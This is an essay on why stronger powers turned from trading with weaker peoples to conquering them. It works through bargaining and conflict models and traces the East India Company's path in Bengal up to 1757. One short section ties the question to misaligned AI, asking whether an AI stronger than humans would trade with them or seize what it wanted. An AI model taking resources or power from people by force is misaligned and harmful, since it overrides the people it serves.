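# When Stronger Powers Stopped Trading with Weaker Peoples and Conquered Them

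## The question and the terms it needs

Stronger powers have often traded with weaker peoples for decades or centuries and then taken control of their land, revenue or government. The English East India Company bought cloth in Bengal for more than a century before it ruled the province. European traders bought furs from Native nations in North America for even longer, but most of the land still went to settlers.

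Trade between stronger and weaker peoples lasted in large part because both sides benefited. In a conquest, by contrast, soldiers die, crops burn, and someone has to govern the territory afterwards. So the switch from trade to conquest needs explaining. Better weapons alone do not explain it, because the stronger side often had them throughout the years when it was content to trade.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) addresses the military half of this puzzle in general terms. Whatever result a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and skip the fighting, even if the winner gains more than it spends. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what prevented a deal, as well as what a power could win by force. Leaders may misjudge, or they may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Or both sides may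 reason well and still fail to settle, either because each has reason to misstate its strength or because of a commitment problem, in which a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Fearon works out only the case in which both sides reason well, but he calls the gap between those who benefit and those who bear the losses "very important empirically", and a history of trading companies would need to consider it.

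### What comparative advantage shows, and where it stops

The economic half of the puzzle rests on comparative advantage. A people has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would, even if it is worse at making everything.

Suppose that in an hour the stronger side can produce 10 units of cloth or 10 of grain, and the weaker side 1 of cloth or 2 of grain. The stronger side is ten times better at cloth and five times better at grain, but it still has a reason to trade with the weaker side. For each unit of cloth it makes, the stronger side gives up 1 unit of grain, while the weaker side gives up 2. The weaker side gives up less to grow grain, only half a unit of cloth for each unit of grain, compared with a full unit for the stronger side.

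At a price of 1.5 grain per cloth, the weaker side works three hours, grows 6 grain and trades it for 4 cloth. It could have made only 3 cloth in that time, so it gains one. The stronger side makes the 4 cloth in 24 minutes and receives grain that would have taken it 36 minutes to grow, so it saves 12 minutes.

David Ricardo gave the argument its classic form in 1817 and illustrated it in a footnote with two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both trades, by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. He should make only shoes, and the other man should make the hats.

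The argument holds, but it is narrower than people often think. First, it does not determine the price. Any price between 1 and 2 grain per cloth leaves both sides better off than not trading. Nearly all the gain goes to the weaker side when the price is close to 1, and to the stronger side when it is close to 2. The two sides settle the price by bargaining, which depends on things the example leaves out.

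Comparative advantage also does not make the trade matter much to the stronger side. If that side becomes ten times more productive again, producing 100 cloth or 100 grain an hour, the ratios stay the same, so it should still sell cloth and buy grain. But the same deal now saves it a little over one minute instead of twelve.

The most serious limit is that Ricardo compared trading only with not trading, and not with taking goods by force. In the example, the stronger side gives 24 minutes of work for 6 grain. If its soldiers can carry the grain off with less than 24 minutes of work, it does better by taking the grain than by buying it, at least once. The advantage may not last, since people who expect to lose their harvest plant less. This comparison counts only the stronger side's work, not the three hours of work that the weaker side loses. The example also leaves out land. If land is scarce,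 the stronger side cannot use the fields that the weaker side works, so it may want the fields and have no use for the farmers.

Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011), in *Trade in the Shadow of Power*, trace the gap to an assumption that trade theorists have made since Ricardo: everyone's property rights are perfectly defined, and enforcing them costs nothing. Inside a well-run state that is a tolerable simplification. Between states, with no authority above them, it is not. Their model drops it. Two countries each make one good, cloth or wine, and each can divert resources into guns. A fraction σ of all output is safe. The two countries divide the rest according to their guns, with the first country getting a share q. Write α for the share of world output that the first country would earn in a perfectly safe market. It then ends up with

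σα + (1 − σ)q

of everything the two produce. This is a weighted average of what a country's goods would earn it and what its guns would win it, and the weight is how safe property is. Take two countries whose goods are equally valued (α = 0.5), and give the first one nine-tenths of the guns. Holding the guns fixed, its share is 50 per cent if all output is safe, 70 per cent if half is, and 90 per cent if none is.

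Countries in the model choose how many guns to build. When nothing is safe and the two start with equal resources, the country whose product is more valuable arms less, because it gives up more valuable output for each gun, and so it ends up with the smaller share. Garfinkel and colleagues concede that these conditions are extreme, and the two countries are far closer to equals than the East India Company and a village of weavers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a people is safe because it makes something others want.

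The threat of seizure also reduces trade before anyone seizes anything. In *Vulnerable Trade*, Anderton and Carter note that conflict over goods discourages people from specialising, to the point where some may do better by making everything for themselves. They give the everyday example of a vending machine, which they describe as defence equipment because its steel and glass stop passers-by from taking the goods without paying.

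### Leverage and the disagreement point

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished making a living by production and exchange from making a living by predation and conflict. He complained that economists had studied almost nothing but production and exchange. He also observed that what a nation can get by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen if it came to war. This fallback, what each side would have if bargaining failed, is usually called the disagreement point.

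In the cloth and grain example, the disagreement point is self-sufficiency. If the weaker side dislikes the price, it can refuse to trade and make its own 3 cloth. Once force is possible, it may no longer have that option, and its disagreement point becomes whatever it would have left after a fight. The worst price it will accept is then much worse, even though the goods, skills and hours of work haven't changed.

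Leverage keeps that price up. It is what the weaker side can withhold from the stronger, or the harm it can do, if cooperation ends. Hunters can stop hunting, warriors can burn a fort, and a people can take its trade and its fighting men to a rival power. The weaker side can lose leverage without losing a single person or weapon if the buyer finds another supplier or the rival power withdraws.

In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who had no leverage at all, being too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to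 imagine themselves in this position and to throw off the restraints of justice, "and even of humanity". The word *imagine* leaves open the possibility that the Europeans were wrong about how helpless the other side was. By Hume's own account, they also abandoned the gentle treatment that humanity was supposed to require even toward people without leverage.

The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Hume on Resentment* that, for Hume, true society includes only rough equals, whose interests help shape the conventions from which duties of justice arise. A people without leverage does badly under the existing rules and has no part in making new ones.

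### From trade to conquest by degrees

Conquest here means taking control of a people's territory, revenue or government by force or the threat of it. Trade and conquest are the ends of a range, and a good way to place a case on it is to ask what the weaker side can still refuse.

In free exchange, the weaker side can refuse the deal. It can also refuse in armed trade, but the buyer has brought guns. Long-distance commerce in early modern Asia was ordinarily armed trade. Garfinkel and colleagues quote one Governor-General of the Dutch East India Company, who told his directors that "we cannot make war without trade nor trade without war". Charles Boone, the British governor of Bombay, said, "If no Naval Force, no Trade". Under a forced monopoly, the weaker side can no longer choose its buyer, and often cannot choose the price. Under a coerced treaty, its leaders sign because refusing would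 be worse for them than signing. Such a treaty is often a cession, which transfers land and the authority over it from one sovereign to another. Under annexation, the stronger side takes the territory whether or not the weaker side's leaders sign.

Real cases do not move through this range in order. Some skip steps, some stay at one step for a century, and it is not always clear which step a deal belongs to. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, place the treaties that the United States made with Indigenous nations on a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft, with no sharp line between voluntary and involuntary. They point out that theories of contract predict worse terms for a party as its outside options shrink. Under good institutions, a signed contract would at least remain in force when that party later grew weaker.

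The treaties also change how we should read Fearon's puzzle. The bargain that avoids a war is a compromise between near equals, but when the sides are very unequal it can be a surrender, in which the weaker side gives up almost everything it would have lost by fighting, so peace is not evidence that the trading relation survived.

Dispossession, the second term needed here, is the loss of land or resources by their holders without free consent, whether through war, coerced treaty, court rulings or statutes. It can happen separately from the loss of self-government, because owning land is different from ruling it. Carlos and colleagues give the example of a Canadian who buys a house in the United States, which gives Canada no right to enforce its laws there. A people can lose its government but keep its fields and pay tax to a new ruler. Or its members can sell fields one at a time under their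 own government, until so many outsiders own land there that the government can no longer make anyone obey it. Carlos and colleagues call this second process a sovereignty spillover.

### Revenue, labour and land

How a weaker people fares depends greatly on what the stronger side wants to take. A conqueror who wants revenue needs taxpayers who are alive and producing something. One who wants labour also needs the people, but doesn't need them to be free, and may work them to death if replacements are cheap. One who wants land may have no use for the people, who are then an obstacle to taking it.

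Adam Smith, in *On Colonies*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), held that a civilised nation's colony grows rich faster than any other human society if it is in empty country, or in country so thinly peopled that "the natives easily give place to the new settlers". Ince (2016), in *Adam Smith, Settler Colonialism, and Cosmopolitan Overstretch*, argues that Smith attacked slavery and other imperial practices but endorsed settler colonies in North America. Smith's economic reasoning about these colonies is the reverse of comparative advantage, because the colony prospers when the earlier inhabitants leave, regardless of what they might have sold.

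### Why people ask this about AI

The same question comes up in the debate over misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers and users do not share. If such a system became stronger than people, would it trade with them or take what it wanted? *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that giving AI systems the rights to make contracts and hold property would keep them at peace with humans through trade, partly because humans may keep a comparative advantage. The colonial record is an obvious place to look for counterexamples.

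### What to ask of each case

A list of conquests proves little by itself. Six questions make the cases comparable.

1. What did each side supply? A good that takes the weaker people's own skill and willing work gives them more leverage than one that a conqueror can dig up or grow with other hands.
2. What would conquest cost? The bill includes the fighting, the governing afterwards, the trade lost, and the risk that a rival power joins in.
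3. Who decided? It might be a king, a parliament or an officer months away from his orders. Often it was a chartered company, a trading firm with a monopoly from its state and in many cases the right to keep troops and make treaties.
4. Who gained? "Britain" or "the company" is usually too coarse an answer, since the shareholders and the men on the spot could want different things.
5. Who paid? The conquered did, but often the conqueror's own public did as well. Smith totted up what Britain spent on keeping its North American colonies and, as Econlib, an online library of economics, recounts, put the costs well above the benefits. He thought the policy lasted because it suited merchants with influence over the government. A conquest can be a bad investment for a nation and a very good one for the people who pressed for it.
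6. What changed before the shift? Greed will not do as an answer, and neither will contempt for the other side, if both were there on the day that trade began. Something that was present throughout can help to explain why conquest was possible. To explain why it came in one decade and not fifty years earlier, one needs something that moved: a price, a rival's departure, a new weapon, an epidemic, a wave of settlers, or a change in who gave the orders.

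## Models of when the stronger party trades and when it takes

Economists who have modelled the choice between trade and conquest mostly conclude that growing stronger is not enough to explain why one side began taking what it had been buying. A stronger buyer can usually get what it wants by paying less for it, and so avoid a war.

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why Native nations and white settlers in North America went from mostly negotiating over land to mostly fighting over it. The settlers arrived with royal charters for land that other people already held. According to a summary of the article on the law-and-economics site Truth on the Market, each side first had to decide whether to press its claim or abandon it. If both pressed, they had to choose between a sale and a fight. The terms each side would accept in a sale depended on the result it expected from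 a fight, which was its disagreement point.

In an invented example, a tract of land is worth V = 100 to the settlers and W = 60 to the people who hold it. If they fight, the settlers win with probability p, and the winner gets all the land. The war costs the settlers c and the holders 10, whoever wins.

By fighting, the settlers can expect pV − c. By buying at a price x they get V − x. So they would rather buy as long as

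x ≤ (1 − p)V + c.

The holders can expect (1 − p)W − 10 from a fight, so they would rather sell as long as

x ≥ (1 − p)W − 10.

If the odds are even (p = 0.5) and war is costly (c = 20), the settlers will pay up to 70 and the holders will accept 20 or more, so both sides do better at any price in between than by fighting.

If the settlers become much stronger, with p = 0.9 and c = 5, they will pay at most 15. The holders' minimum falls to −4, meaning they would give up the land for nothing, and even pay up to 4, to avoid a fight. A deal is still possible. When the two sides agree about the odds, the most the settlers will pay exceeds the least the holders will accept by (1 − p)(V − W) + c + 10, which is always positive if the land is worth at least as much to the settlers as to the holders. So greater power lowers the price, but a war needs some other cause.

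So a people can lose its land without any break in trade. The price it receives gets worse until the land is in effect taken, though it is still formally sold.

American leaders openly compared the cost of buying Native land with the cost of taking it by force. *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (Kades 2000), a legal history of how the United States acquired Native land, quotes George Washington advising Congress in 1783 that buying the land would cost less than going to war for it. The political economist Pelatiah Webster wrote in 1791: "It is much cheaper to purchase their lands, than to dispossess them by force". They had reason to expect war to be expensive. King Philip's War, in 1676, damaged or destroyed over half of Plymouth Colony's towns and killed one in twelve of its adult men. A century later, the United States fought three battles for the region that is now the Midwest and lost two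 of them badly.

### What turns a cheap purchase into a war

The simplest further cause is misjudged strength. Suppose the settlers believe that p is 0.9 and that war will cost them 5, while the holders believe that p is 0.5. The settlers will offer at most 15, but the holders want at least 20. Both sides are being reasonable given their beliefs, but no price satisfies both, so they fight.

The war then corrects the mistake. Kades quotes Hirshleifer's remark that conflict is largely "an educational process", and reports that after one or two colonial victories, the peoples of a region usually concluded that they would lose more than they could gain from further war. Colonists also tried to convince Native leaders of this without fighting, by displaying their numbers and weapons.

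A people that looks strong gets a better price, so it has a reason to look strong whether it is or not, and the buyer learns little from its claims. Sometimes a side instead has a reason to hide its strength until it can use it. Fearon discusses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Before the war, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, perhaps partly because of Japanese secrecy. The British, Japan's allies, had a better idea of what the army could do.

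Misjudgement is a good explanation for wars that come early in a relationship, or soon after new weapons or alliances have changed the odds, but a poor one for a war between neighbours who have traded and fought for a hundred years. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that commitment problems can help explain wars that missing information does not explain well.

In a commitment problem, both sides know today's odds and know that the odds will change. With p = 0.5 and c = 20 again, the holders can expect 20 from a war and the settlers 30. Under a proposed treaty, the holders would give up half the land and keep the other half behind a guaranteed boundary. The holders' half would be worth 30 to them and the settlers' half would be worth 50 to the settlers, so both would do better than by fighting.

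But more settlers arrive every year, and the holders can see that p will reach 0.9. The settlers will then be able to demand the remaining half in return for almost nothing, because the holders would lose more by fighting for it than they could expect to win. If the holders receive only 8 of the 30 before then, the guarantee is worth 8 to them, less than the 20 they can expect from a war now. So they fight, although a treaty that both sides kept would have been better for everyone.

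The settlers could save the treaty by adding 12 up front in a form they could not take back. Cash sales are therefore less exposed to the problem than boundaries, yearly payments and hunting rights, which all depend on how the stronger side behaves later.

Powell thinks that wars often blamed on a prize the sides cannot divide, such as a sacred place or a throne, are commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots for the prize, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser of the draw may go to war anyway.

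The commitment problem is an awkward explanation for conquest because the side with a reason to attack is the one that expects to decline. A rising power does better to wait, since it can get the land on better terms next year. So the model fits a desperate attack by a weakening people, or a long series of treaties that the growing side rewrites whenever it can. It fits a sudden seizure by the stronger side only if that side thinks its lead won't last, perhaps because the weaker people is buying guns or a rival power is approaching.

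Peace can also be expensive. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes on this literature, lists the costs of peace as a separate cause of war. A power that must garrison a frontier indefinitely to keep what it has may think one costly war would be cheaper.

These models assume that the people on each side who choose war also bear its burdens. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* recounts Anderson and McChesney's argument that this stopped being true in the United States in the 1840s. Before the Mexican War, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, which inclined them to look for a peaceful way to get it. Afterwards, a standing federal army could fight for them.

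If the army bears the whole cost of a war, so that c = 0 for the settlers, the two sides can still make a deal at even odds, because the settlers will offer up to 50 and the holders will accept as little as 20. But there is less room for them to disagree about the odds. If the holders think the odds are even, they will still accept 20. Settlers who would have to pay the full 20 for a war will offer that much to avoid one, even if they are certain of winning. If the army pays instead, they will fight once they put their chances above 80 per cent.

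Some people even profit from the war itself, through promotion, supply contracts or votes. For them c is negative. With p at 0.9, a private gain of 15 from fighting is enough to rule out every deal, even if both sides agree about the odds and their country as a whole would do better by buying. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Anderson argued in a later book that wars with Native nations became more frequent after the Civil War chiefly because the army was now permanent and needed an enemy. This claim is much stronger than the claim that the army reduced the burden of fighting on settlers, and it needs evidence of what officers and officials wanted as well as how often they fought.

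### Why the weaker side may fight harder

So far p has been fixed, but each side also chooses how much to spend on fighting. Hirshleifer found that the poorer side often has reason to spend a larger share of what it has, a result he called the paradox of power.

In a simple version, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each takes a share equal to its share of the total fighting effort. If one side starts with 60 units of resources and the other with 40, both end up putting 25 into fighting, which is 42 per cent of the richer side's resources and 63 per cent of the poorer side's. That leaves 50 in the pool, and they get 25 each. The poorer side puts a larger share into fighting because the other side produced most of what they are fighting over, so it loses little by producing less.

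The poorer side can match the richer side's effort only if the richer side starts with no more than three times as much. But a side that starts with 10 against 90 and puts everything into fighting still ends up with nearly a third of what is left. If battles are more decisive, so that a small lead in arms wins almost everything, a side that starts far enough ahead stays ahead.

Hirshleifer's result helps explain why peoples with far less wealth could hold off empires for generations, but it holds only if both sides can turn their resources into useful weapons. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, points out that this condition fails when one side controls the supply of the best arms. In models of this kind, a side that cannot invest in strength is plundered. Leeson asked whether people in that position, too weak to fight and unable to run, could still get a stronger party to trade with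 them.

### Why a dominant party might hold back

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson offered one reason a stronger party might hold back. A bandit who passes through once takes everything, since the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who expects to stay has a stake in his subjects' output, which Olson called an encompassing interest, and this gives him a reason to take only part of it.

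Suppose a district would produce 100 a year if nobody taxed it, and that output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. A ruler who takes everything gets nothing after the first year. At a rate of 50 per cent, output is 50 and the ruler gets 25 every year, the most that any rate can raise. That ruler also gains from making the district richer. If a canal costs 1 and adds 3 to output, the ruler gets back 1.5 in tax. A raider who takes a hundredth of the district's output would get back only 0.03, and so would not dig the canal.

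As Leeson notes, the argument holds only if the ruler's interest is stable and the ruler is patient. A governor who expects to leave in three years has a much smaller stake than a king who expects his son to inherit. The ruler must also want what the people produce, and not just their land.

More importantly, Olson's ruler has already conquered the people he taxes. His encompassing interest gives him a reason to tax them instead of robbing them, which may leave them much better off than raids would. But it also gives him a reason to rule them, since steady revenue is worth more than occasional plunder, so it does not protect a people's own government.

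Leeson's case is closer to trade. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans carried cloth, gin, tobacco and beads from the coast of Angola to villages around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers, and came back with ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and was often stronger than the village, partly because villagers could get guns only from traders like these, who seldom sold them. The caravan could also choose which village to raid and leave with the loot. Villagers who refused to deal with a violent caravan could not stop it from coming back.

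To put example numbers in place of the letters in Leeson's model, suppose a caravan gets 10 from plundering a full storehouse, 8 from trading with the villagers who own it, and 5 from staying at home. If the storehouse is nearly empty, the caravan gets 3 from plunder and 2 from trade. The villagers move first by deciding how much to produce. The caravan robs them if they fill the storehouse and stays at home if they produce only enough to live on. They therefore produce little, and both sides miss a trade that would have benefited them.

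Credit avoids this problem. The caravan hands over its goods now and comes back later for the ivory. The ivory is still in the forest, so there is almost nothing to steal on the first visit. The traders also can't easily take back what they lent, because people soon use up gin and tobacco. Trade is again worth 8 to the caravan, though it has to wait. If it values the later payment at more than five-eighths of the same payment today, lending is better than staying at home, and robbing a bare village is worse than either.

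Leeson supports this with the reports of about twenty European travellers. One, Paul Pogge, described traders who paid elephant hunters in advance for a given number of tusks and then waited months or years for delivery. A debt also gave the lender a reason to keep the debtor alive and to keep other caravans away. The best evidence is that references to credit are rare in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export, and common in the second half, after Portugal had abolished the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. Villagers could leave rubber in the trees until a buyer had paid for it, but they had no such way to keep people from being seized.

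Villages that held much of their wealth in slaves or cattle could not make themselves unattractive targets, so the least patient caravans still robbed them. Leeson argues that these villages covered part of their losses by charging tribute to the caravans that wanted to trade. A patient caravan would pay up to the difference between what it expected to gain from trading on credit and what it could gain from plunder. The tribute was often something the villagers could consume quickly, such as an ox, so that the next visitor could not steal it.

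The evidence also fits other explanations. Traders elsewhere lend to suppliers who have no capital, and a threat of robbery isn't needed to explain why. Leeson's equations also omit the work that villagers would save by not gathering the ivory, which makes repayment look easier to enforce than it probably was. Debt could also be an excuse for violence. One trader, Hassani, took ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not repay him.

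It also did not last. In an earlier draft, Leeson (2004) dates official Portuguese control of part of the region to as early as 1895, but says it was perhaps not really effective until 1910. Low stocks had protected villages from visitors who wanted portable goods, but did not protect them from a state that wanted the territory.

### How many buyers, and did the sellers agree?

The land example treats the settlers as a single bargainer, but there were thousands of them, and they would have bid against each other. In an example that Kades bases loosely on historical prices, two buyers want two tracts that they can resell at three dollars an acre. Each pays two cents an acre if they refuse to compete and a dollar if they compete. Either buyer can take both tracts by outbidding the other, so unless something stops them, they will compete and the sellers will get fifty times as much.

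In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the United States government could acquire land from Native nations. Native negotiators had rejected this idea thirty years earlier, telling American commissioners that they would sell their land "whenever and to whomever we please". Their objection had no effect, because American courts would not uphold a purchase by anyone else. The range of possible prices stayed the same, but as the only buyer, the government could push the price towards the bottom of it.

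The sellers didn't always act as one either. Some nations had no leader who could hold the warriors to an agreement, and a buyer will pay little for a promise that others are free to ignore. Kades reports that Anderson and McChesney thought this partly explained the wars further west. The American Conservative summarises the more general prediction that bargaining should be more common where a tribe's land rights are clear and its neighbours recognise them.

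The example also fixes the land's value to its holders at 60. The land may be worth far more to people who cannot live anywhere else, or whose religion is tied to it, than to the buyer. If W is 200, p is 0.5 and c is 5, the settlers will pay at most 55 and the holders want at least 90, so there is no sale. Peace would still be better than war for both sides, but the holders would now have to buy it with tribute or part of the land.

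Consent is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. Kades objects that raid or trade is a false choice, because the United States mixed purchases with bluff, fraud and threats. He illustrates this with a bargaining game in which peace produces gains of 10. If the United States is tough and the Native side gives way, the United States gets 9 and the Native side gets 1. If the United States gives way instead, it gets 3 and the Native side gets 7. If both are tough, they go to war, and the United States gets 2 and the Native side gets nothing. Even a power that was sure to win a war could therefore gain much more from intimidation than from fighting.

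In this game the threat moves the price within an existing range. A stronger side can also move the range itself. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* adds two steps before the offer. First the settlers choose a level of violence, which here includes threats and settlement that cuts off food or spreads disease. Then the holders choose how much to resist. The settlers name a price after that, and if the holders refuse it, there is war.

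Write λ for the level of violence, with 1 as the lowest possible. The settlers' chance of winning a war is 1 − 1/λ, so it rises from zero at λ = 1 to 80 per cent at λ = 5. The lowest price that the holders will accept is

B / (γλ),

where B is what living with the land is worth to them and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much use they have for what the settlers pay with. Put B at 60 and γ at 1. The lowest price is 60 at λ = 1, 30 at λ = 2 and 12 at λ = 5.

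Violence also costs the settlers something, and resistance raises that cost. If each unit of λ costs them 2.4, including the effect of resistance, the cheapest plan is λ = 5. They spend 12 on violence and 12 on the land, a total of 24 for land that its holders value at 60. The result is a signed agreement without a war, which a historian who counted battles would record as a peaceful sale.

If violence becomes four times as expensive, the settlers use half as much of it and the price doubles. If resistance becomes cheaper, for example because outside allies help, the settlers also use less violence and the price rises. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo illustrate the effect of cost with the Navajos, whom the US Army marched to a prison camp in 1864, where at least a quarter died. Congress let the survivors go home in 1868 because the camp cost too much to run.

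The model oddly assumes that war destroys nothing beyond what the two sides have already spent on violence and resistance, so war breaks out whenever the land is worth less to the settlers than B/γ. If war itself caused further losses, as it does in Anderson and McChesney's account, a sale would be possible in more cases. The historical cases illustrate what the algebra might mean but do not test it.

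Disease is also hard to fit into the model. It killed far more Native people than war did, and Kades thinks settlers had too little medical knowledge to direct it. Its spread was largely accidental, but it still left Native landholders worse off if they refused to sell, so buyers got a lower price.

### What each model predicts

Several of these explanations can be true of the same conquest. They do lead one to expect different things in the record.

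| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing strength alone | Prices fall while sales continue, with few battles | War becomes common even though both sides know the odds |
| Misjudged strength | Wars come early in contact, or after a change in weapons or alliances, and stop after a defeat or two | War between sides that have fought often and recently |
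| Commitment problem | The side that expects to decline attacks first, after quarrels about guarantees | A rising power attacks when it could safely wait |
| Deciders who do not pay | Violence increases when someone else starts paying for it, with the balance of strength unchanged | The people who will bear the costs press hardest for war |
| Encompassing interest | The conqueror leaves producers in place and takes a steady share | A secure, long-term ruler strips the territory |
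| Trade on credit | Buyers pay in advance and sellers keep small stocks, while people and cattle remain targets | Villages with large visible stocks are just as safe |
| Coercion before purchase | Threats, encroachment and the loss of food supplies come before the treaty, and heavier pressure brings a lower price | Prices hold up after heavy pressure |

The growing-strength and coercion-before-purchase models are the hardest to tell apart, because both end in a purchase by treaty at a low price, without a battle. The dates of the weaker side's decline distinguish them. If the game had disappeared and the towns had emptied before the buyer did anything, the buyer took advantage of an existing weakness. If that happened after the buyer's forts, squatters and soldiers arrived, the buyer helped cause the weakness that kept the price low.

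## The East India Company in Bengal, from trade to rule

English merchants had been buying cloth and silk in Bengal for decades when the East India Company settled at Calcutta in 1690. Bengal was a province of the Mughal Empire, whose emperors ruled most of India from Delhi, and it gave them a larger tax surplus than any other province. The Company went on buying for two more generations, but between 1757 and 1765 its employees overthrew three of Bengal's rulers in turn and took over the province's taxes.

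### Silver for cloth

Bengal's weavers made cotton and silk cloth that sold well in Europe. Bowen explains in *The Business of Empire* that English manufactures were hard to sell in Asia, so the Company paid mostly in silver. According to Scroll.in, an Indian news site, £6 million in silver went out in the first half of the eighteenth century, an average of £120,000 a year.

The Company needed the Mughals' permission to trade. In 1717 the emperor Farrukhsiyar issued a decree that freed its goods from customs duty in Bengal in return for a small yearly payment. Company officials wrote passes for the goods, and customs posts let through anything that had one. Ten years later Bengal supplied 70 per cent of the Company's trade, according to Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022).

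The Company also kept a fort at Calcutta, as it did at its other main settlements in India, Madras and Bombay. Before the 1740s each had a garrison of a few hundred men (Marshall 1996, *The Origins of British Empire in India*), enough to guard a warehouse.

Each year the Company's shareholders elected twenty-four directors, who gave orders from London and waited about ten months for the answer to a letter. Their employees in India, known as Company servants, could also trade within Asia on their own account. From the 1720s the Company's own exports stopped growing, but its servants' private trade kept growing. The servants took over a large share of the most profitable shipping around India's coasts and moved into Bengal's inland trade. They had brought little money from Britain and borrowed most of their capital from Indians.

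By 1750 a Company servant in Calcutta traded both for the shareholders, whose business had levelled off, and for himself. His own profits depended partly on the leniency of customs officers working for the nawab, the governor of Bengal.

### The war of 1686–90

The Company had tried force before and lost, as Jon Wilson recounts in *India versus the East India Company* (History Today). In the 1680s its officers in Bengal resented Mughal taxes and believed the Mughals had given better terms to Thomas Pitt, an English merchant who was breaching the Company's monopoly. With the support of James II, the Company sent 19 ships and six companies of soldiers from London. Robins (2012) writes in *The Corporation That Changed the World* that Josiah Child, then the head of the Company, started the war.

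The war ended in a humiliating defeat for the Company. Its fleet scattered, and the Mughals imprisoned the English in Bengal or drove them out. At Bombay they chased the Company's army into its fort. The English sued for peace, and the Mughals let them stay because the English, with their ships, might be useful allies. The settlement at Calcutta dates from that peace.

The Company had misjudged its strength, and for the next half century it bought on Mughal terms, much as the model of misjudged strength would predict. The episode also makes it hard to attribute the conquest of the 1750s to a new willingness to use force. In 1686 the Company's men were already greedy for better terms and thought violence would win them, and on that occasion London agreed.

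### A smaller opponent and a bigger army

The emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, and his empire soon began to break up. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Tirthankar Roy, 2010) describes how the governors of Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad kept professing loyalty to Delhi while they built their own armies and treasuries. In 1739 the Persian ruler Nader Shah sacked Delhi. A nawab of Bengal who quarrelled with the Company could no longer expect an emperor's army to help him.

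Older histories treated this as a collapse that drew the British in against their will. Marshall reports that many historians have since come to see Bengal under the nawabs as a capable state that collected its taxes in cash and borrowed against them from bankers. On this view, the province was worth taking because its government worked and the Company could take over its tax system. Other historians, many of them Indian, reject much of the newer account, especially the idea that British rule grew smoothly out of what came before. Still, the later revenue figures leave little doubt that Bengal had a great deal of revenue to take.

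The Company's own forces also changed after Britain and France went to war in 1744. In 1746 the fighting reached south-eastern India, where both countries had trading companies. In 1747 the directors begged the British government for warships to save their trade from being "utterly destroyed". Ministers sent ships and royal regiments. The Company's men at Madras also began recruiting sepoys, Indian infantry whom British officers trained and commanded. The directors told them to use all these forces only for defence.

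The directors had paid for an army to protect warehouses, but its officers at Madras found they could hire it out. The French had begun lending troops to claimants to thrones in southern India in return for grants of tax revenue, and the British did the same for a rival claimant, Muhammad Ali. He also borrowed heavily from private Britons, who took repayment from his taxes when they could. Berger (1983), in *From commerce to conquest*, adds that Company servants collected large presents from grateful princes, and privileges that helped their private trade.

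The idea of using such an army in Bengal was already circulating in 1751, when a freelance soldier was trying to persuade British ministers that 2,000 European troops could overthrow its government. But the Company's servants at Calcutta had never built up forces as those at Madras had. Welsch (2010) notes in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword* that when Calcutta was attacked in 1756, it could muster about 500 defenders, with one rusty musket for every two of them.

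### The quarrel over Calcutta

The nawabs held that the duty-free passes covered only the Company's own exports. Company servants also used them for their private goods and sometimes sold them to Indian merchants. Each misused pass cost the nawab revenue and gave its holder an advantage over merchants who paid the duty.

Calcutta itself was a second grievance, because a rich town was growing inside the nawab's province under somebody else's laws. Indian merchants and craftsmen were moving there in large numbers, out of his reach. Nobody knows how many. Europeans at the time guessed more than 100,000, which Marshall suspects was far too high, while the historian Edmond Smith gives 400,000 in *Profit, Power, and the Making of Modern Britain*.

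Alivardi Khan, who ruled Bengal until 1756, was convinced that the Europeans wanted the whole coast of India, but he still negotiated with them. In a court history that Welsch quotes, he compares war with the Company to a fire that would start at sea and spread to the land, where nobody could put it out. His grandson Siraj-ud-daula, who succeeded him at 23, was less patient. The Company's servants expected another war with France and were strengthening Calcutta's defences without his permission. They had also failed to acknowledge him as the new ruler. When they rejected his ultimatum, he marched on the town and took it in June 1756. Most of the garrison, including most of the officers, had already fled. Dozens of the prisoners died overnight in a cell that British writers made notorious as the Black Hole of Calcutta.

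When an established ruler attacks a growing rival before it is too late, the attack looks like a case of the commitment problem, and Alivardi's fears fit that reading. Siraj-ud-daula's words fit it less well, since after his victory he told the Dutch that he could exterminate ten such nations as the English. He had judged the Company by the garrison he had just beaten, but the army that would soon defeat him was at Madras.

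### Plassey

Robert Clive, a Company clerk turned soldier, brought an expedition from Madras and recaptured Calcutta early in 1757. In February Siraj-ud-daula signed a treaty that restored the Company's privileges and allowed it to fortify the town. The Company now had most of what it needed to protect its trade. But the nawab might still side with the French, and in March Clive took their post at Chandernagore, a short way upriver.

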